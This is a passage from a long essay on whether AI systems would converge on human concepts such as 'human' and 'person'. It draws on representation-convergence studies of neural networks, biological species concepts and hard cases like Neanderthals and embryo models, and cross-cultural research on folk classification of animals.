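Some pressure to summarise would turn the information into a concept. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect a system to use one if it has to make its predictions through a channel with limited capacity, or if it can't rely on any single input. This seems reasonable, but they offer it only as an intuition. In 2023, Chan and colleagues complained that no theorem showed that different learners would converge on the same abstractions, and Wentworth basically agreed, so the evidence for convergence has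 to come from experiments on networks.

Some other early criticisms are now much weaker. The first theorems held only in an infinite limit, whereas useful concepts are about finite things. Chan and colleagues noted that a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Another reviewer got Wentworth to confirm that one theorem needed infinitely many variables, and asked what it could then show about windows, since there are only finitely many of them. *Natural Latents: The Math* introduced the framework that fixed this, and the 2025 theorem works with two observations and a stated margin of error.

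The same reviewer's deeper complaint was that the mathematics assumed the existence of short summaries that people can compute easily from what they observe. He wanted to know why the world so often allows such summaries. Wentworth called this "a great big gap". The 2025 paper describes when an exact natural latent exists, but whether people, or their wellbeing, give rise to a good approximate one is still an empirical question.

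### Whether concepts depend on goals

Other critics think that learners agree mainly because they resemble each other. One of them invented a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white border around a black centre. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory, but the first will probably develop concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", while the second will probably develop concepts of "border" and "centre". The critic concluded that two systems will share abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, and that this makes the hypothesis close to trivial.

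One answer was to put both players on the same grid. Each then has to predict what the other will do, so each needs the other's concepts. The same would be true of an AI that had to predict people. But the first player would learn about borders only to anticipate its rival, and would still want a black top half.

Another critic argued that even pressure is useful only to creatures who care about large-scale features of a gas, and would be useless to something that cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that caring about the particle wouldn't enable anyone to predict its position, because tiny measurement errors grow so fast that pressure, volume and temperature soon provide all the useful information. He accepted, though, that the natural summaries depend on what an observer can detect.

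Wentworth argued that an AI's goals wouldn't lead it to concepts people couldn't follow, because the systems worth worrying about are general. He compared them to players in a game who learn how to win only near the end. Until then, they do best to gather resources and keep track of whatever might turn out to matter, which favours broadly useful concepts over specialised ones. He thinks such a system could also pick up almost any other natural abstraction when needed, and would probably already track most of the general properties of humans.

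That answer works better for the concepts an AI uses as tools than for those it uses to define its final goals. A commenter pointed out that an arbitrary goal might need concepts that are not natural at all, as well as the natural ones that help achieve it. His human example was "kosher animal". Hardly anyone outside Judaism would come up with this concept unprompted, but anyone predicting what observant Jews eat would have to learn it.

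## Tests of whether neural networks converge on the same representations

The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept, but it doesn't show whether real learners do. Researchers can investigate this in neural networks by recording and comparing their internal activity. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, much as networks learn about the world only through data such as pictures and text.

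### Comparing two networks

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers. The hundredth number in one network doesn't correspond to the hundredth in another, so researchers compare which items each network places close together. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities".

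Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten nearest pictures in the vision network and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the listed pictures had their captions on the other list. Two matches give a score of 0.2, and the score for a pair of networks is the average over all the pictures.

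Better language models scored higher for similarity to the vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues expect networks to keep becoming more alike as they grow, because there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, and a larger network is more likely to find the best solution if there is one. They also think larger networks favour simple solutions more strongly.

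But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the matches weren't due to chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall from 1 was noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose a network places two observations close together when they tend to occur at about the same time. The measure of closeness is then

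K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur within the same short window. If two events each occur in 1% of windows and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and K is about 3.9. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the captions coincide just as often as the pictures do. A network that learns from captions will then arrive at the same values of K as one that learns from pictures.

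Images often can't convey what a sentence can. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which would be hard to show in a photograph. A photograph can show a face and a body, but not whether the individual has rights. Agreement between vision and language models is therefore better evidence about the concept "human" than about "person".

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers calculate similarity scores. Larger networks are usually wider (they use longer lists of numbers) and deeper (they have more layers), and both can raise a score even when two networks have nothing in common.

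Width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item, matters most for global measures such as the popular centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the whole arrangement of items at once. With only 1,024 items and thousands of values for each, many of the values will line up by chance. The CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items, and d/n was as high as 8 in the networks that Gröger and colleagues tested.

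Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144, so deeper networks can look more similar by chance.

To find the true zero, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that the pictures no longer went with their own captions. They then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, a few hundred times. Any score that remained was due to chance. They set the zero point at the level that only 5% of shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement still scored 1:

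corrected score = (observed score − zero point) / (1 − zero point)

If the observed score was 0.30 and the zero point was 0.20, for example, the corrected score would be 0.125.

The nearest-neighbour score needs much less correction. If two networks are unrelated, each of the k neighbours on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, however wide the networks are. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, this chance is about 0.01.

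After correction, global convergence largely disappeared. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours still differed across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which items are near which. This is a weaker claim than global convergence, since networks with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but networks with the same neighbours can be arranged differently overall.

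### Neighbours, distances and fine detail

The contrast between local and global may be slightly misleading. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the nearest-neighbour score ignores distances while the global measures depend on them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each network, it connects all 1,024 items using the 1,023 links with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many of these links two networks have in common.

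All 204 pairs of vision and language networks agreed more than chance would explain on both neighbours and links. Pairs that scored higher on one measure also tended to score higher on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.968. So networks also share some of their global arrangement, when the test doesn't require distances to match.

You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour when the two networks placed it at different distances. The mildest version of this rule kept about 86% of the original neighbour score, a rule ten times stricter kept 39%, and one a hundred times stricter kept 6%. The 6% figure overstates the disagreement, because under that rule a neighbour loses almost two-thirds of its credit when the distances differ by just 1%. All three figures are roughly what we would expect if the distances differed by a little under 20% on average. More tellingly, the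 advantage of larger models also shrank. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and agreement was 0.91 when distances didn't count, and 0.29 under the strictest rule they tried.

All of these results come from about a thousand items, which makes the test easy. The ten nearest items out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and if a collection has only a few pictures of cars, both networks will match a car with those. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items. A vision network could now match a car with another photographed from the same angle, while a language model matched its caption with one about the same model of car. The score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection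 does not by itself explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language held steady.

They also tested 55 language models. Among the recent ones, models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more closely with vision models, although the old trend partly continued on two tests of language prediction. This counts against the expectation that agreement will keep growing with capability.

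Another of their experiments was more encouraging. They had Google's Gemini model write a 500-word description of each picture in a set already sorted into classes. Within a class, agreement between vision and language networks about which items were most alike was 77–85% as high as agreement between two vision networks. So the networks share some fine detail when the text is rich enough, though descriptions longer than about 100 words added little.

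### Where the boundary of "person" falls

These results suggest that very different networks will group people together and separate them from cars and trees. They probably also represent nurses as similar to doctors. But the results don't show where any of these networks would draw the boundary of "person".

A score that compares how two networks arrange things does not measure where a system built on either network would draw the line between persons and everything else. Suppose two networks place a stone, a thermostat, a chatbot, a chimpanzee, an infant, a nurse and a doctor along a line in the same order and at the same distances, and so get a perfect score. A system built on one could still count everything from the chimpanzee onwards as a person, while a system built on the other starts with the infant.

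Ordinary test collections also contain few borderline cases. If ten of the 1,024 Wikipedia items were about borderline persons and two networks gave them entirely different neighbours, a score of 0.135 would fall only to about 0.134. Researchers studying the boundary would need a collection made up mostly of such cases.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose the same internal activity occurs when a network sees a person and when it sees a lifelike mannequin. The activity might represent "person", which would make the network wrong about mannequins, or "person or mannequin", which would make it right. A second network with the same pattern of similarities would be just as ambiguous, so comparing the two can't show which of these the activity represents. The paper suggests looking at the tasks for which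 a network uses a representation, as researchers did when they altered the maze network's activity and watched where the mouse went.

### The world or the human record

People photograph and write about much the same things, so networks that learn from their photographs and text might converge on what people record rather than on the world itself. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because they are "both shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros, who advised three of its four authors and later worked on the 15-million-item test, replied that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for humanlike systems, which could produce humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

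Colour shows how hard it is to tell whether models' representations reflect the world or the people who produced their data. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people see them. They could have learned this from how people talk, but Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement from the colours that occur together in photographs. This seems to favour the view that the arrangement comes from the world, except that ordinary cameras record the light that human eyes can see. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so photographs from a camera built for bees might have led to a different arrangement.

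Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, use such cases to argue, in effect, that most shared representations are convergent rather than natural. (In biology, an animal's "Umwelt" is the world as that animal perceives it.) On this view, networks should form clusters rather than approach a single endpoint, and they should differ in systematic ways. Many vision networks differ consistently from people, relying on texture where people rely more on shape. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation, for instance, can all reveal a solid obstacle. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that networks share structure but argues that there is no good reason to infer a Platonic reality behind it.

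Networks that have never seen human text or photographs provide a better test. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models used in chemistry, materials science and biology. Some had learned from the positions of atoms, some from chemical formulas written as strings, and some from proteins, while a few were ordinary language models. The representations of models that read strings and models that read atomic positions matched more closely than those of vision and language models do. The better a materials model predicted energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues mainly used a neighbour-based measure, the type that still showed agreement after Gröger's correction. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common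 "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models of atoms.

This is good evidence that the world can make models converge without human descriptions, at least for atoms. Humans still influenced the results, because scientists chose which structures to include and many of the models learned from simulations based on human theories. Training data also mattered more than design. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same data were more alike than models with the same design but different data.

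Nearly all the models did badly on molecules very different from their training data, yet their representations were very similar because they all left out the same kind of information. Agreement among networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right on unfamiliar inputs. If several AIs agreed about whether a digital copy of someone was a person, they might all be missing the same thing.

Another test changes the training data and keeps the network the same. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compares human brains with three copies of one vision network, each trained on 10 million images. One copy was trained on the kinds of scenes people usually photograph, another on microscope images of cells, and the third on satellite images. If the world alone determined the representations, the choice of images should matter little, given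 enough of them. Gröger and colleagues cite this study among work that attributes convergence partly to training data.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on the concept "human" by training networks on uncaptioned footage from unattended wildlife cameras and checking whether the networks separated humans from other large animals. Such a test is harder to imagine for "person" or "wellbeing", since so much of the evidence about them is what people say and write.

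An AI trained on the human record may well learn our concepts whichever explanation is right. Which one is right matters more if later systems learn mostly from simulations or their own experience, because they could then lack concepts that came only from the record.

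## Homo sapiens: how sharp the biological category is

"Human" is the strongest candidate for a concept fixed by facts about the world alone, because biologists can sort animals into species without first agreeing on what matters morally. A geneticist and an anatomist working separately would put the same eight billion people in Homo sapiens and leave out every chimpanzee. But biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. The main ones classify living humans the same way but differ on extinct relatives and laboratory creations.

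### Three ways to define a species

The zoologist Ernst Mayr's biological species concept groups organisms that can interbreed and produce fertile offspring. People from every part of the world can have children together, and nobody has recorded a hybrid between a human and any other living animal. The test applies to populations, so an infertile woman or a five-year-old belongs to the species through the population she was born into. The test doesn't work for organisms that reproduce without sex, such as bacteria.

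The phylogenetic species concept groups organisms by a unique shared ancestry. Researchers can't observe mating in extinct populations, so they often look for the smallest distinguishable group with its own line of descent. *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene* warns that this approach can underestimate variation within a species. Someone with only a few skulls could easily mistake two regional forms for two species. This problem doesn't arise with living humans, because their populations blend into one another.

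The ecological species concept groups organisms that share a niche, roughly a way of making a living. It fits humans least well, since people have lived by hunting seals, growing rice and writing software. A niche broad enough to cover all of these, such as living by cooperation and techniques learned from others, would probably also include Neanderthals, who made tools and hunted in groups.

Biologists who prefer different definitions of species still tend to recognise the same ones. In the comments on Why Evolution Is True's *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens, not a different species* (2026), the evolutionary biologist David Hillis argues with the blog's author, Jerry Coyne. Coyne defends Mayr's concept, while Hillis thinks of species as lineages that evolve independently. Hillis remarks that they agree in practice about what counts as a species, at least for organisms that reproduce sexually.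 We should expect such agreement if species are natural abstractions, though two evolutionary biologists are far from independent learners.

### Why ancestry predicts so many traits

Zack Davis argues in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) that a category based on descent is useful because an animal's genome helps cause nearly all its other features. If you see a blowhole, you can guess that the animal is a dolphin and therefore has flippers. Once you know it is a dolphin, though, seeing the blowhole gives you no further evidence about the flippers. This is the mediation condition from the natural latents theorem, with dolphin DNA as the latent variable.

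"Finned animals that swim" is also a real cluster, and it includes both dolphins and salmon. They look alike because both adapted to water, but the resemblance doesn't go much further. Dolphins are warm-blooded, have eyelids, nurse their young and sleep with half their brain at a time. Knowing that dolphins are mammals helps predict features that aren't part of the definition of a mammal.

Members of a species are so alike partly because complex organs evolve in steps. A useful gene has to spread through nearly the whole population before natural selection can favour a second gene that depends on it. Anatomists can therefore say that the adult human skeleton has 206 bones after examining only a small fraction of people.

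Davis concedes that descent may be of little use to someone who only watches nature documentaries, but a vet would soon need it. Similarly, an automatic door only has to detect a moving body of about the right size, but a doctor depends on thousands of facts that hold for people because they are related to one another.

A learner can find these groups without knowing about evolution. Aristotle distinguished whales and dolphins from fish in the fourth century BCE, and speakers of Old High German called the bat a kind of flying mouse rather than a bird. So a capable AI that studied animals would very probably arrive at something close to our concept of the human species, even if nobody taught it the word.

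### A kind of thing or a single historical thing

Philosophers disagree about what sort of concept Homo sapiens is. Evolution makes it unlikely that any species has an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else does, though Aristotle and many later thinkers held that every species has one. Mutation can remove any trait from some future member, and other species may share the trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Pandas, for example, have their own version of the opposable thumb.

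The philosopher Richard Boyd kept the idea that species are natural kinds, groupings that reflect real structure in the world and support many inductions. In his account, a species is a cluster of traits that usually occur together, plus the mechanisms that keep them together. A member can lack some of the traits, as a three-legged dog does. Dogs tend to have four legs because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar environmental pressures.

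One difficulty with Boyd's account is that species also contain lasting differences, such as those between males and females or between caterpillars and butterflies. A second is that the mechanisms vary from place to place and change over time, so the account has to explain why they all belong to one species. Most biologists would say they do because of common descent, but Boyd made similarity the deciding criterion.

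Michael Ghiselin and David Hull concluded that a species is an individual, one historical thing whose parts are organisms, rather than a kind. Copper is copper anywhere in the universe, but an evolving species has to be a connected chain of generations, because natural selection can spread a trait only if parents pass it on. Hillis similarly compares a species to a river, which people still regard as real even if an island splits it in two for a mile.

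Evolving Thoughts' *What is an individual* describes one of the intermediate positions, Paul Griffiths's proposal that a species has a historical essence in its members' shared origin.

An exact duplicate of a person that arose by chance on a distant planet would have a strong claim to be human on Boyd's view, because it would be just like us, but it would not be human on Hull's, because it would have no place in our family tree. Hull's view also makes a baby who will never be able to speak or reason fully human, because her parents were. A concept that relied on similarity alone might treat her as a doubtful case.

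In *On Human Nature* (1986), Hull argued more broadly that biology gives no support to the idea that all humans are essentially the same, and asked why they would need to be the same to have human rights. He also rejected the weaker view that an animal is human if it has enough of the traits on a list. If taxonomists look only at which traits go together, he wrote, they can divide organisms into species in indefinitely many ways.

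That last point is a problem for the view that every learner will find the same clusters. Davis's argument partly answers it, because a learner that asks why traits go together will favour groups based on descent. The gap between living humans and living chimpanzees is also so wide that nearly any sensible way of counting traits would reveal it. Hull's warning matters more for closely related groups, where the choice of traits can determine which clusters a learner finds.

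Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts Hull's case against essences but thinks we can still speak of human nature. He defines it as the traits that most humans have because of how their species evolved. This includes walking on two legs but not the belief that water is wet, which people learn from experience. Machery compares a description of human nature to a bird's entry in a field guide, and stresses that it doesn't determine who belongs to the species. Ramsey (2012), in *Human nature in a post-essentialist world*, considers this account scientifically suspect and not very useful, and proposes one based on clusters of traits in human life histories.

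Machery's distinction matters whichever account of human nature is best, because an AI could learn an excellent description of what humans are typically like and then use it to decide who is human. Most people would fit it, but some of those who can't walk or speak might not, and they are often the people who most need protection.

### Neanderthals and Denisovans

Neanderthals are the best-known hard case. They descended from a population that left Africa about 400,000 years ago, and they had children with our ancestors before disappearing about 40,000 years ago. Most people without sub-Saharan African ancestry get about 1–2.4% of their DNA from Neanderthals, according to Live Science's *Scientists discover 2 new 'ghost' lineages that contributed DNA to modern humans* (2026). Asians and Oceanians also get 0.1–6% from Denisovans, another extinct group.

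The biological species concept counts both groups as human, since the hybrids were fertile enough to leave descendants. Coyne holds this view, and Hillis reaches the same conclusion through his own concept, because the lineages merged when they met. The phylogenetic concept can separate them, since Neanderthal skeletons have a distinctive set of features. The ecological concept could go either way, depending on how broadly one describes the niche.

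*Were Neanderthals and Homo sapiens 'good species'?* argues for treating the two as separate species despite their interbreeding. Zoologists find similar traces of mixing in many animals that they still classify as different species, so complete reproductive isolation would be an unfair test for humans. Meneganzin and Stringer (2024), in *Homo sapiens, Neanderthals and Speciation Complexity in Palaeoanthropology*, admit that the boundaries are frustratingly hard to find, but maintain that researchers still need to name species. Coyne himself grants that where to draw the line between slight and complete isolation is somewhat subjective.

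Newer genetic work makes the boundary harder to draw. *Recovering signatures of archaic hominin introgression using ancestral recombination graphs* (Zhang, Biddanda and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find DNA from extinct groups without a sample from them. The method detected DNA from unidentified "ghost" populations in both Africans and non-Africans. Some of it lies in stretches of the genome that contain no Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA and that some researchers had taken to be specific to Homo sapiens. One of the ghost lineages is nearly two million years old, so the DNA of living people doesn't come from a single, cleanly separated group.

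The choice is also partly ethical. *Delineating species in the speciation continuum* proposes using human populations, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees, as yardsticks for classifying other animals. Neanderthals fall in the grey zone between the two. The paper favours counting them as Homo sapiens, but calls this an ethically important decision in which non-scientists might have a say. Hillis thinks that if Neanderthals were alive today, everyone would consider it racist to say they weren't human. He is probably right, and if so, people would decide the question partly by how they thought Neanderthals should be treated.

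### Cells, embryos and bodies

Some present-day cases are hard for a different reason. Something can be human, as human skin is, without being a human being, which is a whole living organism.

HeLa cells come from a tumour that doctors removed from Henrietta Lacks in 1951, and laboratories still grow them. They are human by descent, but they usually have between 70 and 90 chromosomes instead of 46, reproduce by dividing, and live only where people culture them. In 1991 the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed classifying them as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*. Few biologists adopted the name, but the ecological species concept supports the classification, and so arguably does the phylogenetic one, since the cells form a recognisable line. The biological species concept doesn't apply, because the cells never mate. No one thinks a dish of HeLa cells is a human being,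 because the cells don't make up an organism.

Embryo models are harder to classify. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used human stem cells, without egg or sperm, to grow structures resembling a 14-day-old human embryo. Such a model is human if the test is its genes or its cells' descent, but not if the test requires fertilisation. A third test is whether it could develop into a baby. Nobody knows whether future models could, and the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research forbid placing one in a womb to find out.

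Chimeras are animals with cells from more than one source. Also in 2023, researchers in Guangzhou grew pig embryos whose early kidneys consisted of 50–60% human cells, and ended the experiment within 28 days. Those kidneys were mostly human by cell count, but the embryos had pig parents and a pig's body plan, so they were pigs by both descent and anatomy. The biological concept would become harder to apply if human cells in such an animal produced eggs or sperm, and the same guidelines forbid breeding animals in which that could happen. Conversely, nobody doubts that a patient who receives a pig's kidney is human.

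A brain-dead body on a ventilator is clearly Homo sapiens by all three species concepts. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead because her brain had stopped working. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to that standard, and machines and nursing kept her body going until June 2018. She died in 2013 by the brain-based criterion and in 2018 by the older criterion of breathing and circulation. Biologists can identify the body's species, but that doesn't settle whether she was alive in those four and a half years, or whether there was still a person to protect.

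Such cases are rare, partly because researchers, ethics committees and lawmakers try to prevent them. The rules on embryo models and chimeras stop people from making beings that would blur the boundary.

### The missing intermediates

*Pollination ecotypes and the origin of plant species* recounts Darwin's view that species differ from well-marked varieties only because the forms that once connected them have gone extinct.

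Richard Dawkins pictures this for humans as a line of women, each holding her mother's hand, that runs back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. If that ancestor lived six million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, the line contains about 240,000 women. Each is the same species as her mother by any reasonable test. A second line runs forward from the ancestor to a living chimpanzee. If everyone in both lines were alive today, there would be no obvious place to stop counting individuals as human.

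Coyne instead attributes the gaps to barriers to breeding, which he argues keep species distinct even where they live side by side. Both explanations apply to humans and chimpanzees, because the intermediates between them died and the barrier to breeding has stopped new ones from appearing. Repeated interbreeding, however, may have absorbed the Neanderthals. Coyne discusses a mathematical model in which this could have happened, assuming there were only 5,000–7,000 Neanderthals and ten to a hundred times as many Homo sapiens. As he notes, such a model can show only that this was possible.

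Ring species show how much the boundary between species can depend on which populations are alive. In a ring species, neighbouring populations can interbreed, but those at the two ends cannot. Five such populations around a mountain range would form one species as long as genes could pass along the chain. If a disease wiped out the middle population, the rest would count as two species under the biological concept, even though no surviving animal had changed.

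An agent that could edit bodies or copy minds could fill the gap around humans again, and barriers to breeding wouldn't stop it. It could make a thousand small changes to a family over several generations, each no larger than the ordinary difference between parent and child. If the last generation couldn't have children with unedited people, it would be a new species under the biological species concept. It would still be human by descent alone, but descent would no longer predict much about its members, because ancestry is informative only when each generation mostly copies the one before.

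The agent could also produce human traits without human descent, for instance by assembling a genome from scratch and growing a body from it. The result would probably be human on Boyd's view, and also under the biological concept if it could have children with people. On Hull's view it would not be human, unless copying a human genome counts as a kind of descent. A mind copied from a person into a computer would have no body or genome, so it would not be human under any of the three species concepts, even if it remembered the person's childhood.

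At present, either a face or a DNA sample is enough to tell whether someone is human. Suppose that one in five beings with a human face had no human ancestors. Seeing a human face would then leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about descent, close to the 0.81 bits left by a friend's report in the made-up example about wellbeing. It would be almost as hard to tell from a single observation whether someone was human as whether they were doing well, and the natural latents theorem would no longer guarantee that two learners shared the concept of a human.

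This is a problem for the third step in the hopeful argument, which says the concept will continue to apply to the same beings. An AI's concept of the species will very likely match ours in today's world, and it could guide the AI well as long as new people came into being in the usual way. An AI that cared about Homo sapiens under any of the three definitions would care about everyone alive now. But if their great-grandchildren were heavily genetically edited, they might count as Homo sapiens under one definition and not under another, and two AIs could disagree about whether to include them without either being wrong about the biology.

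## How different cultures classify living things

Biologists might agree about species because they learn from much the same textbooks. People who have never studied zoology provide a more independent test. As Mayr recounted in *A Tenderfoot Explorer in New Guinea*, he spent 1928 and 1929 studying animals in five of the island's mountain ranges. This was years before he proposed the biological species concept. He described the people of the Arfak Mountains as hunters rather than farmers, and the men liked to wander about with bow and arrow looking for birds. By his later count, they had 136 names for the 137 bird species he could distinguish, and confused only two drab warblers.

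Bird species are easy to tell apart because birds are active by day and many differ in colour and song. Mayr also thought that species are easiest to see in a single place. Anyone can notice the gaps between these local groups without a theory. Atran (1998) explains in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* that Mayr called them "nondimensional species".

### Berlin's ranks

The anthropologist Brent Berlin found that people in many cultures arrange plants and animals in similar levels, or ranks:

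| Rank | Animal example | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | animal | plant |
| Life form | mammal | tree |
| Generic species | dog | oak |
| Folk-specific | poodle | white oak |
| Folk-varietal | toy poodle | swamp white oak |

Most folk classifications have three to six ranks, according to Medin and Atran's *The Native Mind*. The middle rank contains by far the most groups. For large vertebrates and flowering plants, these groups often match a scientific species or genus. People rarely need to distinguish species from genus, because most genera have only one species nearby. This is true of 40 of the 58 tree genera around Chicago and 158 of the 229 in part of the Guatemalan rainforest, or 69% in both places. Humans are an extreme case, since our genus has only one living species anywhere.

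The match is worse for small creatures. ISKO, a society that studies how people organise knowledge, describes folk classifications as accurate for game animals but much coarser for ants. Local customs also affect classification more at the lower ranks. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala distinguish red mahogany from white mahogany, though the red is no redder than the white. They prefer the red kind for its deeper grain, and probably call it red because they associate that colour with the east wind, which brings rain.

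### Sorting mammals in Guatemala and Michigan

In 1997 López, Atran, Coley, Medin and Smith compared how Itza' elders and students in Michigan group mammals. The Itza' farm and hunt in the rainforest. The researchers chose elders because few younger people still spoke the language. Twelve people in each group sorted cards naming their local mammals into piles of animals that "go together by nature". They then combined the piles into larger ones for as long as they wished, and finally split the original piles into smaller ones. The researchers measured the distance between two animals by the stage at which someone first grouped them together.

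People within each group agreed well enough for the researchers to combine their answers into one classification per group. Atran reports that the two classifications agreed substantially with each other and with a scientific one based on anatomy and descent. Both came closest to the scientific one at about the level of the family, such as the cat family. The students had studied science at school, but their classification was no more accurate than the Itza' one.

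The two groups also made some of the same mistakes. Both groups put cats with dogs, apparently because both families include large, fierce predators, although each has closer relatives among the other carnivores. Both groups put the opossum, a marsupial, near skunks and porcupines, and neither had another local marsupial to compare it with. Only the Itza' grouped monkeys with squirrels and other animals that live in trees, and they counted bats as birds. The students knew that bats were mammals but placed them next to rats.

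This agreement depended on how the researchers worded the question. When they first asked the Itza' to sort animals by similarity, people gave conflicting answers based on how they used the animals. They might group horses with cows because tapirs don't carry loads, or tapirs with cows because nobody eats horses at festivals. They produced a classification like those found elsewhere only when asked which animals "go together by nature". A sceptic could say the researchers kept changing the question until they got the answer they expected.

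But there is also some historical evidence, which no experimenter prompted. When the Itza' first encountered horses, in the sixteenth century, they identified the animals as a kind of tapir, and they still use the same name for both. The tapir is the only native animal in the horse's scientific order, though the Itza' use the two animals in completely different ways. They seem to have classified animals either by their nature or in one of several practical ways, depending on the question they were answering.

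The two groups also reasoned differently from their similar classifications. They were asked, for example, whether a new disease that affects coyotes and wolves is more likely to affect all mammals than one that affects coyotes and cows. The students overwhelmingly chose the disease of coyotes and cows, because those animals are less alike. The Itza' showed no such preference, and on some questions they chose the more varied pair less often than chance would predict. They tended to think about how a disease might spread, such as by bats biting both goats and mice.

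Much of the difference probably comes from how much people know about the living things in question, rather than from culture. American parks workers also chose the more varied pair less often than chance when the questions were about tree diseases. The Itza' did value variety in other tasks, such as deciding whether to judge a forest's productivity from one plot or several.

They also thought a fox was more likely to share a property with a cat than with a dog. They noticed the fox's doglike snout and paws, but gave more weight to its size and how it hunts. So learners can recognise the same animals, and even notice the same similarities, but draw different conclusions from them.

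### Whether people count as animals

Atran claims that only cultures with some exposure to Aristotle have regarded humans as animals. He points out that we usually think of an animal as a member of its species but of a person as an individual, and that a special ability to recognise faces and voices helps us do this. It is useful to know which neighbour failed to share food last winter, but knowing which particular lion is about to attack makes little difference. If he is right, the everyday concept "human" is closer to "person" than to the name of a species. Some cultures also count certain animals or places as persons.

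In the 1980s, the psychologist Susan Carey studied how children in Boston think about living things. She told them that a human, a dog or a bee had an unfamiliar body part, such as an omentum, and later asked what else had one. Four-year-olds told about the human thought many animals had one too, but those told about the dog or bee mostly didn't. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparing them with people. Researchers have replicated the pattern in several other cities, according to *Humans (really) are animals*, a study of how picture books influence the way urban five-year-olds relate people to animals.

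Medin, Waxman and colleagues (2010), in *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning*, repeated Carey's task with 381 children aged from four to ten. They came from Chicago, a rural and mostly white part of Wisconsin, and the neighbouring reservation of the Menominee, a Native American people. Each child learned that either humans or dogs have an omentum, and a day or two later answered questions about 16 other pictures, from a bear to a pencil. The researchers looked for two signs of human-centred thinking, and found this among the four- and five-year-olds:

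| Community | Extended the fact to other animals more from humans than from dogs | Extended it more from humans to dogs than from dogs to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Yes | Yes |
| Rural white Wisconsin | No, more from dogs | Yes |
| Menominee | Yes | No |

Only the Chicago children showed both signs, so the full pattern doesn't appear to be universal. But each rural group showed one of them, and the difference between the two rural groups on the second sign was not statistically reliable at any age. The Menominee result may also partly reflect the place of bears in Menominee culture, where the origin story says that people came from the bear. Among the youngest children taught that humans have an omentum, 86% of the Menominee children said that bears have one too, compared with 67% in Chicago and 52% in rural white Wisconsin.

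Herrmann, Waxman and Medin found no human-centred pattern in urban three-year-olds, so it seems to emerge in urban children at about four. By nine or ten, children in all three communities extended the fact more readily from dogs than from humans. Medin and colleagues suggest that urban children learn the human-centred view from the people around them. Experience with animals might matter too, but owning a pet made no reliable difference.

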